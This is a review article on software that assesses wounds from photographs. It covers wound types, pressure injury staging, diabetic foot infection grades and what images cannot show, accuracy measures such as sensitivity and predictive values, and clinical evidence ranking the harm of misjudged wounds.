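# Automated wound assessment from photographs: accuracy, missed infection and safety requirements

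## Wound types, stages of infection and measures of accuracy

Automated wound assessment is the use of software to evaluate a wound from a photograph, which a nurse, patient or relative often takes with a phone. The software estimates what type of wound it is, how deep the damage goes, whether it looks infected, or how soon a clinician should see it. Most of these tools are neural networks trained on photographs that clinicians had labelled. Some newer ones are multimodal models, which are general-purpose AI models that take both images and text.

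Automated wound assessment is most appealing outside the hospital. *Infection-Reasoner* (Busaranuvong, Saadati Fard and colleagues, 2026) describes home visits and outpatient follow-up in which carers without specialist training have to judge a wound from its appearance and a few bedside observations. Some infected wounds then reach a specialist too late, while many uninfected ones are referred unnecessarily. Both are errors of triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Under-triage means giving a patient less urgent care than the condition needs, here by rating an infected wound as uninfected or as less severe than it is, and over-triage means giving more urgent care than needed. Counts of a tool's triage errors mean little without knowing what the tool had to recognise.

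### Wound types and their causes

Wound types are named mostly for their presumed cause. Clinicians first separate acute wounds, such as surgical cuts and grazes, which heal quickly and in an orderly way, from chronic wounds, whose healing stalls. A January 2026 review, *Machine Learning Applications for Venous Ulcer Assessment and Wound Care*, puts the normal healing period at roughly 4 to 12 weeks and lists venous, arterial, diabetic foot and pressure ulcers as the major chronic types.

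A diabetic foot ulcer is an open wound on the foot of a person with diabetes, usually caused by a combination of several kinds of damage. According to *Advancing preclinical research with reconstructed in vitro skin models mimicking non-healing wounds*, a March 2026 review, loss of feeling exposes the foot to injury, while damage to the nerves that control muscles and sweating shifts weight onto the wrong parts of the foot and dries the skin. Diseased blood vessels deliver less oxygen, and high blood sugar weakens the immune cells that fight bacteria. *Clinical applications of machine learning for infection assessment in diabetic foot ulcers* (Lysnychka, Rostoka and colleagues, 2026) reports that these ulcers affect 18.6 million people a year worldwide and that more than half become infected at some point.

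Venous ulcers form when failed valves or a blockage in the leg veins stop blood from draining properly. Pressure in the veins stays high until fluid leaks into the tissue and the skin breaks down. Venous ulcers make up over 70% of leg ulcers, according to *The Wound–Heart Axis*, a September 2026 review. They tend to occur near the inner ankle, and *Dysregulated Repair in Aging and Disease* describes the skin around them as swollen, hardened and stained with iron pigment from old blood.

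Arterial ulcers have the reverse problem, too little blood getting in, which doctors call ischaemia. They appear mostly on the feet and toes and hurt severely. The types also overlap. *Thermotherapy for Chronic Wounds* includes a class of mixed ulcers, and diabetic foot ulcers often involve some ischaemia. According to *Guidelines on the diagnosis and treatment of foot infection* (Senneville, Albalawi and colleagues, 2023), disease of the leg arteries is rarely the main cause of a diabetic foot ulcer, but it makes infection more likely and its outcome worse. A tool that returns a single type for each photograph does not show this overlap.

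Pressure injuries (formerly called pressure ulcers, and commonly bedsores) come from sustained pressure, alone or together with shear, the sideways drag of tissue over bone. *Pressure injury* (Velozo, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which the damage reinforces itself. The load squashes cells and closes small blood vessels. The damaged cells set off inflammation, and the inflamed tissue swells, which raises the pressure inside it and cuts the blood supply further. Hours can pass before the damage shows on the skin. In adults, the usual sites are the base of the spine and the heels. An injury from a medical device, such as a breathing tube, tends to take the shape of the device.

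Surgical wounds differ from other types in that their cause is known. The main concern is surgical site infection, which is infection of the operation wound or the tissue beneath it, usually counted if it occurs within 30 days of surgery. The risk depends on factors including the type of operation, how contaminated the site was and how long the surgery took.

### Pressure injury categories

Clinicians also describe pressure injuries by how much tissue they have destroyed. Most clinical settings build on definitions from the National Pressure Injury Advisory Panel (NPIAP). In Stage 1 the skin is intact but has a red patch that does not turn pale when pressed. In Stage 2 part of the skin's thickness has gone, leaving a moist pink or red bed, or there is a blister filled with clear fluid. No fat or dead tissue is visible. Stage 3 goes through the full thickness of the skin, exposing fat. In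 Stage 4 a clinician can see or directly feel muscle, tendon, ligament, cartilage, bone or the fibrous sheet around muscle.

Two further categories cover injuries whose depth is not visible. An unstageable injury is a Stage 3 or Stage 4 wound hidden under slough (soft, usually yellowish dead tissue) or eschar (dark, leathery dead tissue). A deep tissue pressure injury is a persistent deep red, maroon or purple area, sometimes with a blood-filled blister. It may rapidly open into a deep wound or fade without loss of tissue, and nobody can be sure which when the photograph is taken.

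NPIAP/EPUAP/PPPIA's *Classification* (2026) warns that pressure injuries do not progress from Stage 1 through to Stage 4 and do not heal back down the scale. New tissue fills a healing Stage 4 wound without replacing the lost muscle or fat, so most experts call it a "healing Stage 4". Without the wound's history, a single photograph could easily make it look less severe. A shallow wound can also be Stage 4 where there is little fat, as on the bridge of the nose. A Stage 2 wound can have a yellow-white bed that looks like the slough of Stage 3 but is the lower layer of the dermis. Visible hair follicles are one clue that helps tell them apart.

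More important for software, a stage measures damage and does not identify its cause. A clinician has to establish that pressure made the wound before applying the scale, and the joint guideline states that the system should not be used to describe tissue loss in other wounds. The classic example of a condition mistaken for a pressure injury is incontinence-associated dermatitis, skin inflammation from prolonged contact with urine or stool. It can look like a shallow pressure injury over the same part of the body, but it has a different cause and so needs a different treatment plan. Skin tears and leg ulcers can also be mistaken for pressure injuries. To tell them apart, a clinician considers where the wound is, whether the patient can move and what has been touching the skin, and most of this information is not in the photograph.

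### Grades of infection

Every open wound contains bacteria, so finding them does not establish infection. Infection means that microorganisms have invaded the tissue and multiplied there, and the body is reacting. The International Working Group on the Diabetic Foot and the Infectious Diseases Society of America therefore define diabetic foot infection by signs that a clinician can observe. Their current joint guideline, by Senneville and colleagues, has four grades.

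| Grade | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 1, uninfected | No local or whole-body signs of infection |
| 2, mild | At least two of: swelling or hardening; redness reaching more than 0.5 cm but less than 2 cm from the wound; tenderness or pain; warmth; pus. No other cause of the inflammation, such as gout or a fracture |
| 3, moderate | Redness reaching 2 cm or more from the wound edge, or infection deeper than the skin and the tissue just under it (tendon, muscle, joint or bone), or both. No whole-body signs |
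| 4, severe | Any foot infection with at least two of: temperature above 38 °C or below 36 °C; heart rate above 90 a minute; more than 20 breaths a minute, or low carbon dioxide in the blood; white cell count above 12,000 or below 4,000 per cubic millimetre, or more than 10% immature white cells |

An "O" after grade 3 or 4 means the bone is infected (osteomyelitis). A patient with proven bone infection is graded at least 3(O), even if the foot shows fewer than two signs of inflammation.

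Treatment depends on these boundaries: the guideline advises against antibiotics for uninfected ulcers, recommends treating nearly all mild infections outside hospital, and says to consider admission for every severe one. The boundary between moderate and severe depends entirely on measurements that cameras don't make. Two feet could look the same in a photograph but belong in grades 2 and 4. The boundary between mild and moderate depends partly on a distance, which can't be measured from an ordinary photograph unless it shows a ruler or another object of known size beside the wound.

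Another weakness of the grades is that nerve damage, poor blood supply and weak immunity, which are common in these patients, can mask the signs of infection. Senneville and colleagues strongly recommend the classification but rate the certainty of the evidence as low. The International Wound Infection Institute's *Wound Infection in Clinical Practice* (2022), a consensus document for all wound types, lists the system as a valid indicator of amputation risk but with low agreement between raters.

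The same document describes a wider continuum. In contamination, microorganisms are present but presumably not multiplying. In colonisation, they multiply to a limited extent without provoking a marked reaction from the body or delaying healing. Local infection provokes a reaction but stays in the wound and within 2 cm of it. Spreading infection extends further, sometimes into muscle or body cavities, and systemic infection affects the whole body, with fever, confusion or organ failure in the worst cases. Earlier versions included "critical colonisation", the point at which bacteria overwhelmed the body's defences. The institute's experts dropped it in 2016 because nobody could identify such a point. A tool that reports infection only as yes or no therefore simplifies a continuum.

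Local infection can be overt or covert. The overt signs are redness, warmth, swelling, pus, new or worsening pain, a worsening smell, and a wound that breaks down and grows. The covert signs, which clinicians see mainly in chronic wounds, are overgrown or easily bleeding new tissue, pockets in that tissue, more fluid, and healing slower than expected. None of the covert signs is among the five that define a mild foot infection. A foot ulcer with only covert signs would therefore count as locally infected on the continuum but not reach grade 2 on the foot scale. Studies that use different definitions can classify the same wound differently even if each applies its definition correctly.

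According to the consensus document, redness and hardening at the edge of a surgical wound are not reliable signs of infection, and the signs to look for are edges that pull apart, increasing fluid and pain, and a rise in heart rate or morning temperature.

### What a photograph can show

Sorting the signs by how a clinician detects them gives a rough upper limit for any tool that has nothing but the picture.

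| Sign | In a photograph? | What limits it, or what it takes instead |
|---|---|---|
| Redness (erythema) | Yes | Lighting can hide or exaggerate it; harder to see on dark skin |
| Pus | Yes, if present | Low resolution, or a wound cleaned before the picture |
| Dead tissue | Yes | It may conceal the depth of the wound |
| Wound edges pulling apart, growing wound | Yes | Clearest in a series of pictures |
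| Swelling | Partly | A flat image; a series helps |
| Warmth | No | Touch or a thermometer |
| Pain or tenderness | No | The patient's report, which nerve damage can make unreliable |
| Smell | No | Someone at the bedside |
| Hardness, or gas crackling under the skin | No | Pressing the tissue |
| Fever, fast pulse, fast breathing | No | Measurement |
| Bone at the bottom of the wound | Only if exposed | A sterile metal probe |
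| Markers of inflammation in blood | No | A laboratory |

The foot guideline defines a wound with only warmth and tenderness as mildly infected, but a photograph shows neither sign. Lysnychka and colleagues give the related example of an ulcer that looks only slightly red in a picture but would feel markedly hot to an examiner. In remote care, clinicians partly compensate by asking the patient about warmth, pain and smell and by comparing pictures over time. A tool could include the same questions, but its assessment would no longer rely on the photograph alone.

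Guidance conflicts on whether to add a heat camera. The International Wound Infection Institute thinks that a local rise in temperature, together with photographs, may help in a first assessment of a diabetic foot by telemedicine. A year later, Senneville and colleagues suggest not using foot temperature to diagnose soft-tissue infection, however it is measured, because studies in hospital patients found little benefit. Their recommendation is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence, and telemedicine is not meant for hospital patients, so the question remains open. For now, it is hard to treat a thermal image as a substitute for an examination.

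Blood tests only partly fill the gap. In some studies, about half of patients with a diabetic foot infection had a normal white cell count. The guideline reserves other blood markers, such as C-reactive protein, for cases where the examination is inconclusive.

### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the strength of red, green and blue. An image classifier passes those numbers through many layers of arithmetic to produce a score for each possible answer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, often millions of them, until the scores fit the labels on the training photographs. *A Candidate Verification Gate for Reducing False-Positive Staging* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete example, an Android application at a hospital in Daejeon, South Korea. The application fits the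 photograph into a square of 640 by 640 pixels, and a detector draws boxes around anything that might be a pressure injury. The application cuts out each box with a little surrounding skin, shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels and divides every colour value by 255, so that they all lie between 0 and 1. A second network then gives the cut-out a score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches the threshold of 0.70, a third network assigns one of Stages 1 to 4; otherwise, the application gives no stage.

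Han and colleagues state that their score is not a calibrated probability (one that matches how often the answer is right), so a score of 0.70 does not mean a 70% chance of a pressure injury. They also state that a rejected box does not prove the skin is healthy. They added the extra check because a network that can output only four stages assigns one of them to any input, including normal skin or a different kind of wound.

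Infection-Reasoner, a multimodal model built by Busaranuvong and colleagues, takes the whole photograph without cropping, writes out reasoning about the signs it finds, and ends with "infected" or "uninfected". A nurse can check the reasoning. However, a written answer may not come with a score, and without one, users cannot adjust the threshold for calling a wound infected.

### Measures of accuracy

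In an invented example, a tool examines 1,000 wounds, of which 100 are infected. Prevalence, the share of wounds that have the condition, is 10%. The tool flags 90 of the infected wounds and misses 10. It clears 720 of the 900 uninfected wounds and flags the other 180.

| | Infected | Uninfected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 true positives (TP) | 180 false positives (FP) | 270 |
| Cleared | 10 false negatives (FN) | 720 true negatives (TN) | 730 |
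| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four measures follow from the table:

- Sensitivity, the share of infected wounds that the tool flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 90 / 100 = 90%.
- Specificity, the share of uninfected wounds that it clears: TN / (TN + FP) = 720 / 900 = 80%.
- Positive predictive value, the chance that a flag is right: TP / (TP + FP) = 90 / 270 = 33%.
- Negative predictive value, the chance that an all-clear is right: TN / (TN + FN) = 720 / 730 = 98.6%.

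So two in three flags are false alarms, even though the tool catches nine in ten infections. The 180 false positives are over-triage and the 10 false negatives are under-triage. The under-triage count leaves out any severe infections that the tool recognises but calls mild, because a sensitivity for "infected or not" counts them as correctly detected.

Predictive values move with prevalence. Writing p for prevalence, the positive predictive value is

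sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

and the negative predictive value is

specificity × (1 − p) / [specificity × (1 − p) + (1 − sensitivity) × p].

If the same tool is used in a specialist clinic where half of the 1,000 wounds are infected, it flags 450 infected and 100 uninfected wounds, so a flag is right 82% of the time. But it also clears 50 infected wounds and 400 uninfected ones, so one all-clear in nine is wrong, compared with one in 73 in the previous example. A high negative predictive value measured where infection is uncommon is therefore a poor guide to how reliable an all-clear will be where infection is common.

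Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is the easiest figure to report, but it can mislead when infection is uncommon. The invented tool scores 81%, while a tool that called every wound uninfected would score 90%. Busaranuvong and colleagues list a real system from 2015 with an accuracy of 95.6%, a positive predictive value of 40% and a sensitivity of 31%, which means it missed more than two-thirds of infections. If those figures all describe the same test images, only about 4% of the images showed infection, and calling every image uninfected would have scored about 96%, slightly higher than the system did.

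A tool's sensitivity and specificity depend on its threshold, the score at which it flags a wound as infected. Lowering the threshold flags more wounds, so sensitivity rises or stays the same, while specificity falls or stays the same. Where to set it depends on the consequences of each type of error. Researchers who want a measure that does not depend on the threshold report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model scores a random infected wound above a random uninfected one, with 0.5 equal to guessing and 1.0 to perfect ranking. A high AUC shows that a good threshold may exist, but the tool may not be using it.

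The same measures apply to a clinician's examination. The International Wound Infection Institute reports that individual signs on one 12-sign checklist had sensitivities between 18% and 81% and specificities between 56% and 100%, so it advises clinicians to consider several signs together when deciding whether to suspect infection.

All of these measures also assume that someone knows which wounds were infected. The judgement or outcome that a study treats as the truth is its reference standard, and its quality varies, sometimes within one study. In the test by Han and colleagues, a specialist wound-care nurse had staged the pressure injuries, but the team took the labels for the other images from public collections, and no clinician rechecked them. Infection is harder to label, because clinicians who work from photographs alone lack the same signs as the software. If a warm, tender wound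 shows no visible signs of infection, they label it "uninfected", and a tool that clears it is scored as correct.

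## Clinical evidence on the harm done by misjudged wounds

Mislabelling a wound harms the patient mostly through the treatment that follows. Confusing two conditions that need nearly the same care does little harm, but confusing two whose treatments conflict can lead to the loss of a leg. Both errors count equally in an accuracy score.

### Venous and arterial ulcers

Venous and arterial ulcers can both appear as a slow-healing wound near the ankle. The main treatment for a venous ulcer is compression with firm bandages, which push fluid out of the swollen tissue and help the veins return blood to the heart. An arterial ulcer needs more blood, so a surgeon may have to widen or bypass a blocked artery. If the leg's blood supply is very poor, firm bandages can squeeze the small vessels shut. The skin underneath may then die, and in the worst cases the patient loses the leg. The evidence for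 this injury is mostly case reports and surgeons' accounts, which show that it happens but not how often.

Nurses therefore check the blood supply before they apply compression. They feel for pulses in the foot and divide the blood pressure at the ankle by the pressure in the arm. *Clinical outcomes in people with diabetes‐related foot infections* (Malone, Bergamin and colleagues, 2024) graded a ratio above 0.8 as no ischaemia and a ratio below 0.4 as the worst grade. However, *The acute diabetic foot* (Giurato, Da Ros and colleagues, 2026), an Italian expert document, warns that a pulse in the foot does not rule out arterial disease, and that patients with nerve damage often lack the pain that would reveal it. A photograph shows neither pulses nor pressures, so an image classifier's label of "venous ulcer" is not sufficient reason to start compression.

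Studies of infected feet give some idea of the harm that can follow when arterial disease goes unnoticed. Ndosi, Wright-Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Prognosis of the infected diabetic foot ulcer*, followed 299 people at 25 centres in England for a year. Ulcers healed in 58% of patients without signs of arterial disease and in 34% of patients with them. At the Sydney hospital that Malone and colleagues studied, treatment failed in 30% of soft-tissue infections in patients with arterial disease and in 12% of those in patients without it. These figures measure the harm of having the disease, which is larger than the harm of overlooking it, but clinicians have to notice the disease before they can restore blood flow to the leg.

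Treating a venous ulcer as arterial deprives the patient of compression, so the ulcer stays open longer. But a nurse can start compression as soon as someone corrects the diagnosis.

Ischaemia can also look like infection. According to Giurato and colleagues, the skin around a wound may redden when an artery suddenly becomes blocked. Antibiotics do not reopen the artery. Some patients have both problems in the same foot and need immediate antibiotics as well as urgent surgery or a procedure to reopen the artery.

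### Pressure injury, dermatitis and deep tissue injury

Early pressure injuries and incontinence-associated dermatitis both redden the skin of the pelvic region. In *Effects of a transformer-based AI-based application to support incontinence-associated dermatitis*, Pinnekamp, Priester and colleagues (2026) report that nurses often confuse the two and that patients are then treated wrongly or late. The priority for a pressure injury is to take the load off the tissue by turning the patient and using a suitable mattress, whereas the priority for dermatitis is to keep urine and stool off the skin, clean it gently and apply a protective barrier.

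The evidence that misjudged wounds harm patients is weaker than the warnings suggest. Pinnekamp and colleagues cite studies in which patients with incontinence-associated dermatitis stayed in hospital longer, were readmitted more often and had higher care costs. But those studies compared patients with and without dermatitis, not patients who were correctly and incorrectly labelled, and people with incontinence are often sicker to begin with.

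Mistaking a pressure injury for dermatitis is more dangerous than the reverse, because the patient may go on lying on the injury and the damage can reach muscle or bone. If a nurse mistakes dermatitis for a pressure injury, the patient gets turned more often than necessary while the skin stays wet. This still does some harm, because dermatitis itself raises the risk of pressure injury and infection. The two can also occur together. Brehmer, Seibold and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Classification of Pressure Ulcers and Incontinence-Associated Dermatitis Using Multimodal Deep Learning*, gave their expert annotators a separate label for photographs showing both. A nurse who is unsure can relieve the pressure and protect the skin at the same time, a simple and safe default that few of the other confusions have.

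Poor light or dark skin can hide the difference in colour between a deep tissue injury and a Stage 1 injury. Both need immediate pressure relief, so the wrong label does little harm at that point if staff act promptly. The danger is in the follow-up, because staff may reasonably expect a Stage 1 patch to fade once the pressure is relieved and may not look again for a day or more. In that time, a deep tissue injury can break down into a full-thickness wound, sometimes despite good care. It is hard to attribute the final wound to the mistake, because the deep tissue may have been dead before anyone took the photograph.

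Pressing on red skin to see whether it turns pale helps distinguish pressure damage from other redness, and a single photograph cannot replace this test. Pinnekamp and colleagues counted the test as one of their indicators of good care.

### Inflammation without infection

Pyoderma gangrenosum is a rare disease in which the immune system destroys skin. It often starts as a pustule or minor wound and can grow within days into a large, painful ulcer with purple, overhanging edges. Redness and pus make it look like a spreading infection, and a swab can't confirm whether it is one, because any open wound contains bacteria.

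The treatments for pyoderma gangrenosum and infection conflict, so mistaking either condition for the other can harm the patient. Surgeons cut dead and infected tissue out of an infected wound, but in pyoderma gangrenosum a fresh injury can set off more of the disease, so each operation may enlarge the ulcer. Doctors treat pyoderma gangrenosum with steroids or other drugs that suppress the immune system. If the patient has a spreading infection instead, these drugs weaken the body's defences against it.

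In a typical case report, a surgical wound reddens and breaks down, the team suspects infection and operates again, and the wound grows. The team then takes the growth as proof that it removed too little tissue. Dramatic cases are more likely to be reported, so case reports can't show how often this happens. In such cases, a tool that reported "infected" could make things worse, because its answer would agree with the surgeons' first guess at every step.

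Acute Charcot foot is another inflammatory condition that looks like infection, and diabetes clinics are more likely to see it. After a small injury to a foot without feeling, excessive inflammation weakens the bones, and the foot becomes hot, red and swollen. Giurato and colleagues write that it closely resembles cellulitis (infection of the skin and the tissue beneath it), gout, a sprain or a clot in the leg. If the patient keeps walking, the weakened bones can collapse and permanently deform the foot. A patient who is sent home with antibiotics for supposed cellulitis, and not told to keep weight off the foot, is likely to keep walking. Giurato and colleagues therefore want clinicians to consider Charcot foot first when a patient with nerve damage has a hot, swollen foot.

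### Ulcers that are skin cancers

Some ulcers are cancers from the start. Basal cell and squamous cell carcinomas can form an open sore on the leg, and a melanoma on the sole that lacks dark pigment can resemble a diabetic ulcer. In other patients, a squamous cell carcinoma develops in a wound or scar that is years old. Tumour tissue can be red and moist and bleed easily, much like the new tissue in a healing wound.

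Only a biopsy can confirm that an ulcer is cancerous. Clinicians usually take one when an ulcer has a raised or rolled edge, grows in an unusual way or fails to heal despite proper treatment. If a cancer is missed, a tumour that a surgeon could have cut out under local anaesthetic may, over weeks or months, invade deeper tissue or spread. A classifier that offers only wound types cannot label an ulcer as cancer. If a nurse photographs the same ulcer every fortnight, the classifier could return a plausible "venous ulcer" each time, and the repeated result could make clinicians less likely to order a biopsy.

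### Outcomes of infected foot ulcers by grade

Ndosi and colleagues recruited people with diabetic foot ulcers whose clinicians suspected infection and planned to prescribe antibiotics, then reviewed their records after 12 months. The ulcer had healed in 45.5% of patients, surgeons had amputated part of the foot or leg in 17.4%, and 15.1% had died. Half of the amputations took place within two months. The death rate is probably a little off, because the team needed consent to include survivors but not to include patients who had died. Ndosi and colleagues put the true figure between 13% and 16.4%.

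Later studies report outcomes by grade. Malone and colleagues recorded 647 infections prospectively between 2018 and 2023. They defined treatment failure as clear worsening that forced a change of treatment, such as stronger antibiotics, unplanned surgery or hospital admission. In *Staged management of infected diabetic foot ulcers*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) reviewed the records of 300 patients at a hospital in Harbin, China.

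| Grade | Healed within 12 months (Ndosi and colleagues) | Treatment failed, soft tissue only (Malone and colleagues) | Healed (Zhang and Zhang) | Any amputation (Zhang and Zhang) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, mild | 53% (55 of 104) | 8% (13 of 170) | 90% (88 of 98) | 2% (2 of 98) |
| 3, moderate | 42% (78 of 185) | 23% (28 of 123) | 71% (90 of 126) | 16% (20 of 126) |
| 3(O), moderate with bone infection | Not separated | Not included | 53% (18 of 34) | 47% (16 of 34) |
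| 4, severe | 30% (3 of 10) | 52% (17 of 33) | 33% (14 of 42) | 67% (28 of 42) |

All three studies show worse results at higher grades, although the percentages differ widely. The Harbin figures need the most caution because the study was retrospective and left out patients with incomplete records. Its count of healed patients is also inconsistent: the four grades add up to 210, but the stated total is 204. The English study had only ten severe cases.

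The severe patients in Harbin already had a high risk of amputation when they arrived, and the right grade would not have removed it. They were older than the mild group, 64% of them had arterial disease (compared with 22%), and their ulcers had been open for a median of 16 weeks instead of 6. The table therefore doesn't show that calling a severe infection mild raises the risk of amputation from 2% to 67%.

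The studies differ on how much the grade adds after adjustment for such differences. In the English data, patients with moderate or severe infection healed at 0.65 times the rate of those with mild infection. After Ndosi and colleagues adjusted for arterial disease, ulcer depth, ulcer age and other factors, the ratio was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.41), so the difference could have been chance. Zhang and Zhang, who made their own adjustments, still found 2.84 times the odds of non-healing at grade 3 or above. The adjustment for depth may explain part of the discrepancy, because a deep infection counts as at least moderate by definition, and correcting for depth therefore removes some of the effect of the grade. The English analysis covered only healing, and grade could still matter for amputation or death.

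Risk is generally lower outside specialist centres, but infection is still associated with worse outcomes. *Prediction of outcomes in subjects with type 2 diabetes and diabetic foot ulcers* (2023) followed patients with new foot ulcers in Catalan primary care for 12 months. Of these patients, 73.8% healed, 12.1% needed an amputation and 9.7% died. Patients with infection died at about three times the rate of the others, although the confidence interval (1.05 to 8.94) is compatible with anything from almost no difference to a ninefold one.

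Correcting a misjudged wound assessment later cannot undo an amputation. Lysnychka and colleagues cite an analysis in which more than half of patients died within five years of a major amputation for diabetes. Much of that mortality reflects how ill these patients already were.

### How fast a mild infection gets worse

Researchers can't ethically leave mild infections untreated, so the evidence on speed is indirect. The nearest figure is the 8% failure rate in Sydney, where patients had antibiotics and saw a specialist team every week or two. There were still seven minor amputations among the 170 mild episodes, though no major ones. Patients wrongly sent home without treatment would presumably do worse, but nobody knows by how much.

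In the same study, patients with soft-tissue infection reported symptoms for an average of only 4.7 days before they came in, yet 156 of the 326 infections were already moderate or severe. Nearly all of these patients had nerve damage, so some had probably been infected for longer without feeling it. Even so, many infections seem to pass the mild stage within a week.

Zhang and Zhang explain that sheets of tough tissue divide the foot into compartments, and that infection can travel along them and along the tendons towards the leg. Swelling inside a closed compartment raises the pressure, which cuts off the blood supply and kills more tissue. Giurato and colleagues therefore want patients with gas gangrene, necrotising fasciitis (infection that destroys the tissue around the muscles) or compartment syndrome to reach a specialist centre within hours. They allow 24 to 48 hours for an abscess,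 gangrene or acute bone infection without whole-body signs. These limits come from expert agreement, not from trials of different waiting times.

Bone infection is slower and harder to spot. In Sydney, specialists who could examine the foot and order scans recognised 37% of the bone infections only after the first assessment, on average about five weeks later. *Associations between specialty care and improved outcomes among patients with diabetic foot ulcers* (2023) covers 55,409 patients in Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people. About 11% of those who started with an early-stage ulcer developed a bone infection during an average follow-up of 20 months.

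The harm from a false all-clear therefore depends heavily on when somebody next looks at the wound. A mild infection that a nurse re-examines two days later will usually still be treatable outside hospital, but the same error is far more dangerous if the next appointment is in three weeks.

### What late referral can show about cause

Patients who reach a specialist late do worse in every study here, but that doesn't establish how much of the difference the delay caused. The National Diabetes Foot Care Audit (2024) recorded 122,030 foot ulcers in England and Wales between 2018 and 2023. Of patients who saw a specialist within two days of first consulting a health professional, 51% were alive and free of ulcers 12 weeks after the specialist's assessment, compared with 36% of those who waited two months or more.

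According to the audit's summary, shorter waits led to better outcomes. However, an ulcer still open after two months is likely to be slow to heal, and ulcers that heal during the wait may never reach the specialist. The late group would therefore contain a disproportionate share of slow-healing ulcers even if waiting did no harm. The comparison also does not adjust for age or other illness, and it includes all foot ulcers, infected or not.

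Trends over time also don't show whether faster specialist assessment prevents major amputations. The National Diabetes Foot Care Audit's *NDFA Interval Review* (2022) covers 2014 to 2021, when the share of professionally referred ulcers that a specialist saw within 13 days rose from 61% to 69%. The share of ulcers that were severe at that first visit, by a general ulcer score rather than the infection grade, fell from 52% to 48%. The rate of major amputation within six months stayed at about 2.7% for severe ulcers and 0.6% for the rest. Because the improvement in speed was modest and major amputation is rare, a real benefit could easily have gone undetected.

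*The analysis for time of referral to a medical center among patients* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) covers 668 people with moderate or severe foot infections at a hospital in Taiwan. Of those admitted within about 9 days of the ulcer starting, 10.5% had a major amputation or died in hospital, compared with 21.2% of those admitted after more than 59 days.

Each extra day of delay raised the odds of a bad outcome by 0.6%, which compounds to about 43% over 60 days. But 79% of the late group had arterial disease, compared with 52% of the early group, and arterial disease leads to amputations even without delay. Among patients with arterial disease alone, the daily increase was 0.4%, or about 27% over 60 days, so some of the association remains after this crude correction. The early group also did better even though it had slightly more patients with whole-body signs of infection, which would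 normally worsen its results.

In *Delayed standard care in diabetic foot ulcers*, Shan, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a prospective study of 400 patients in Shenyang, China. After adjustment for other factors, a delay of more than seven days between noticing a problem and getting standard care was associated with 1.85 times the odds of amputation (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.08). Shan and colleagues describe their framework as non-causal. They also relied on patients to remember when the problem began, and patients facing amputation may try harder to remember. In *Prognostic Markers of Diabetic Foot Ulcer Healing in A Resource‐Limited Setting*, Naemi and Abbas (2026) found that the risk of non-healing among 1,075 patients rose by 0.5% with each day's delay. This increase is similar in size to the Taiwanese one, though for a different outcome.

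None of these studies measured the delay that matters most for triage software, which is the time from the start of infection, or from a wrong all-clear, to treatment. How long an ulcer has been open doesn't show how long it has been infected, since a two-month-old ulcer may have become infected only two days ago. The case that delay harms patients with severe infection is strong, mainly because of how infection spreads in the foot. The cohort studies are consistent with this but provide only weak support. The effect of delaying treatment of a mild infection by a day or two is unknown and may well be small.

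Shan and colleagues also found that patients who first went to a non-specialist had about twice the odds of delay compared with those who went directly to standard care, and patients who first treated themselves had more than four times the odds. In interviews, patients described a reduced sense of urgency and competing advice. A reassuring answer from a phone could plausibly delay care in the same way.

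### Needless antibiotics and referrals

Over-triage also harms patients, though usually less per case. The *Australian guideline on management of diabetes-related foot infection* (2021) adopts the international advice against using antibiotics to prevent infection or speed up healing in uninfected foot ulcers. The panel made this a strong recommendation although it rated the evidence as low quality. It reasoned partly that antibiotics need to be preserved for patients who benefit from them.

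*Preoperative Antibiotic Administration Does Not Improve the Outcomes of Operated Diabetic Foot Infections* (2024) concerns patients with actual infections who were due to have surgery. Even these patients did not benefit from antibiotics before the operation, and side effects of antibiotics are frequent in such frail patients. This undermines the idea that an early course is always a harmless precaution, though it doesn't justify withholding antibiotics from a patient with sepsis.

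Antibiotics can also make it harder to identify the bacteria causing an infection. In Harbin, laboratories grew bacteria from only 55% of severe infections, compared with about 80% of mild ones, and Zhang and Zhang suspect that earlier antibiotics are part of the reason. Without a positive culture, doctors have to guess which drug will work. Resistance makes guessing riskier. Of the 95 samples with *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of wound infection, 43 contained the strain that resists methicillin and related drugs.

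Needless referrals are harder to judge because, according to the audit for England and Wales, every new diabetic foot ulcer should get early expert assessment, infected or not. Referring a patient with an uninfected foot ulcer to a foot clinic is therefore good care. Sending that patient to an emergency department at night is over-triage if the wound could have waited for the clinic. A tool that judges a foot ulcer uninfected should never cancel the clinic referral.

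Extra referrals use up capacity. Twenty teams that tried to shorten waits in the audit's improvement project found that more patients came at first and that services had to plan for the increase. In 2022–23, the share of patients who saw a specialist within 13 days of referral ranged from 5% to 100% across providers. Where the queue is already long, a false alarm can delay care for a patient who has an infection.

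### The errors ranked

The ranking below starts with errors that can cause death or loss of a limb. Among errors of similar severity, those that are harder to undo rank higher. The order is a matter of judgement because the evidence ranges from large cohorts to case reports. The ranking does not account for how often each error occurs.

| Rank | Error | Worst realistic outcome | Can later correction undo the harm? | Evidence |
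|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Severe infection judged mild or absent | Death or major amputation | No, and hours may count | Cohorts by grade; size of the delay effect unknown |
| 2 | Severe ischaemia missed, or an arterial ulcer compressed | Loss of the leg | Only before tissue dies | Cohorts on arterial disease; case reports on compression |
| 3 | Spreading infection treated as pyoderma gangrenosum | Sepsis under immune-suppressing drugs | Sometimes, if noticed quickly | Case reports |
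| 4 | Skin cancer judged an ordinary ulcer | Spread of the cancer, death | Only before it spreads | Case reports and series |
| 5 | Moderate infection judged mild or absent | Bone infection, amputation | Partly | Cohorts by grade; late-referral studies |
| 6 | Pyoderma gangrenosum treated surgically as infection | Much larger wound, lasting scars | Partly | Case reports and small series |
| 7 | Charcot foot judged to be cellulitis | Collapsed bones, permanent deformity | Not after collapse | Expert guidance |
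| 8 | Pressure injury judged to be dermatitis, or deep tissue injury judged Stage 1 | Deep wound | Partly, through months of healing | Mostly clinical reasoning |
| 9 | Mild infection judged absent | Progression to a higher grade | Usually, if someone rechecks within days | Indirect, from treated patients |
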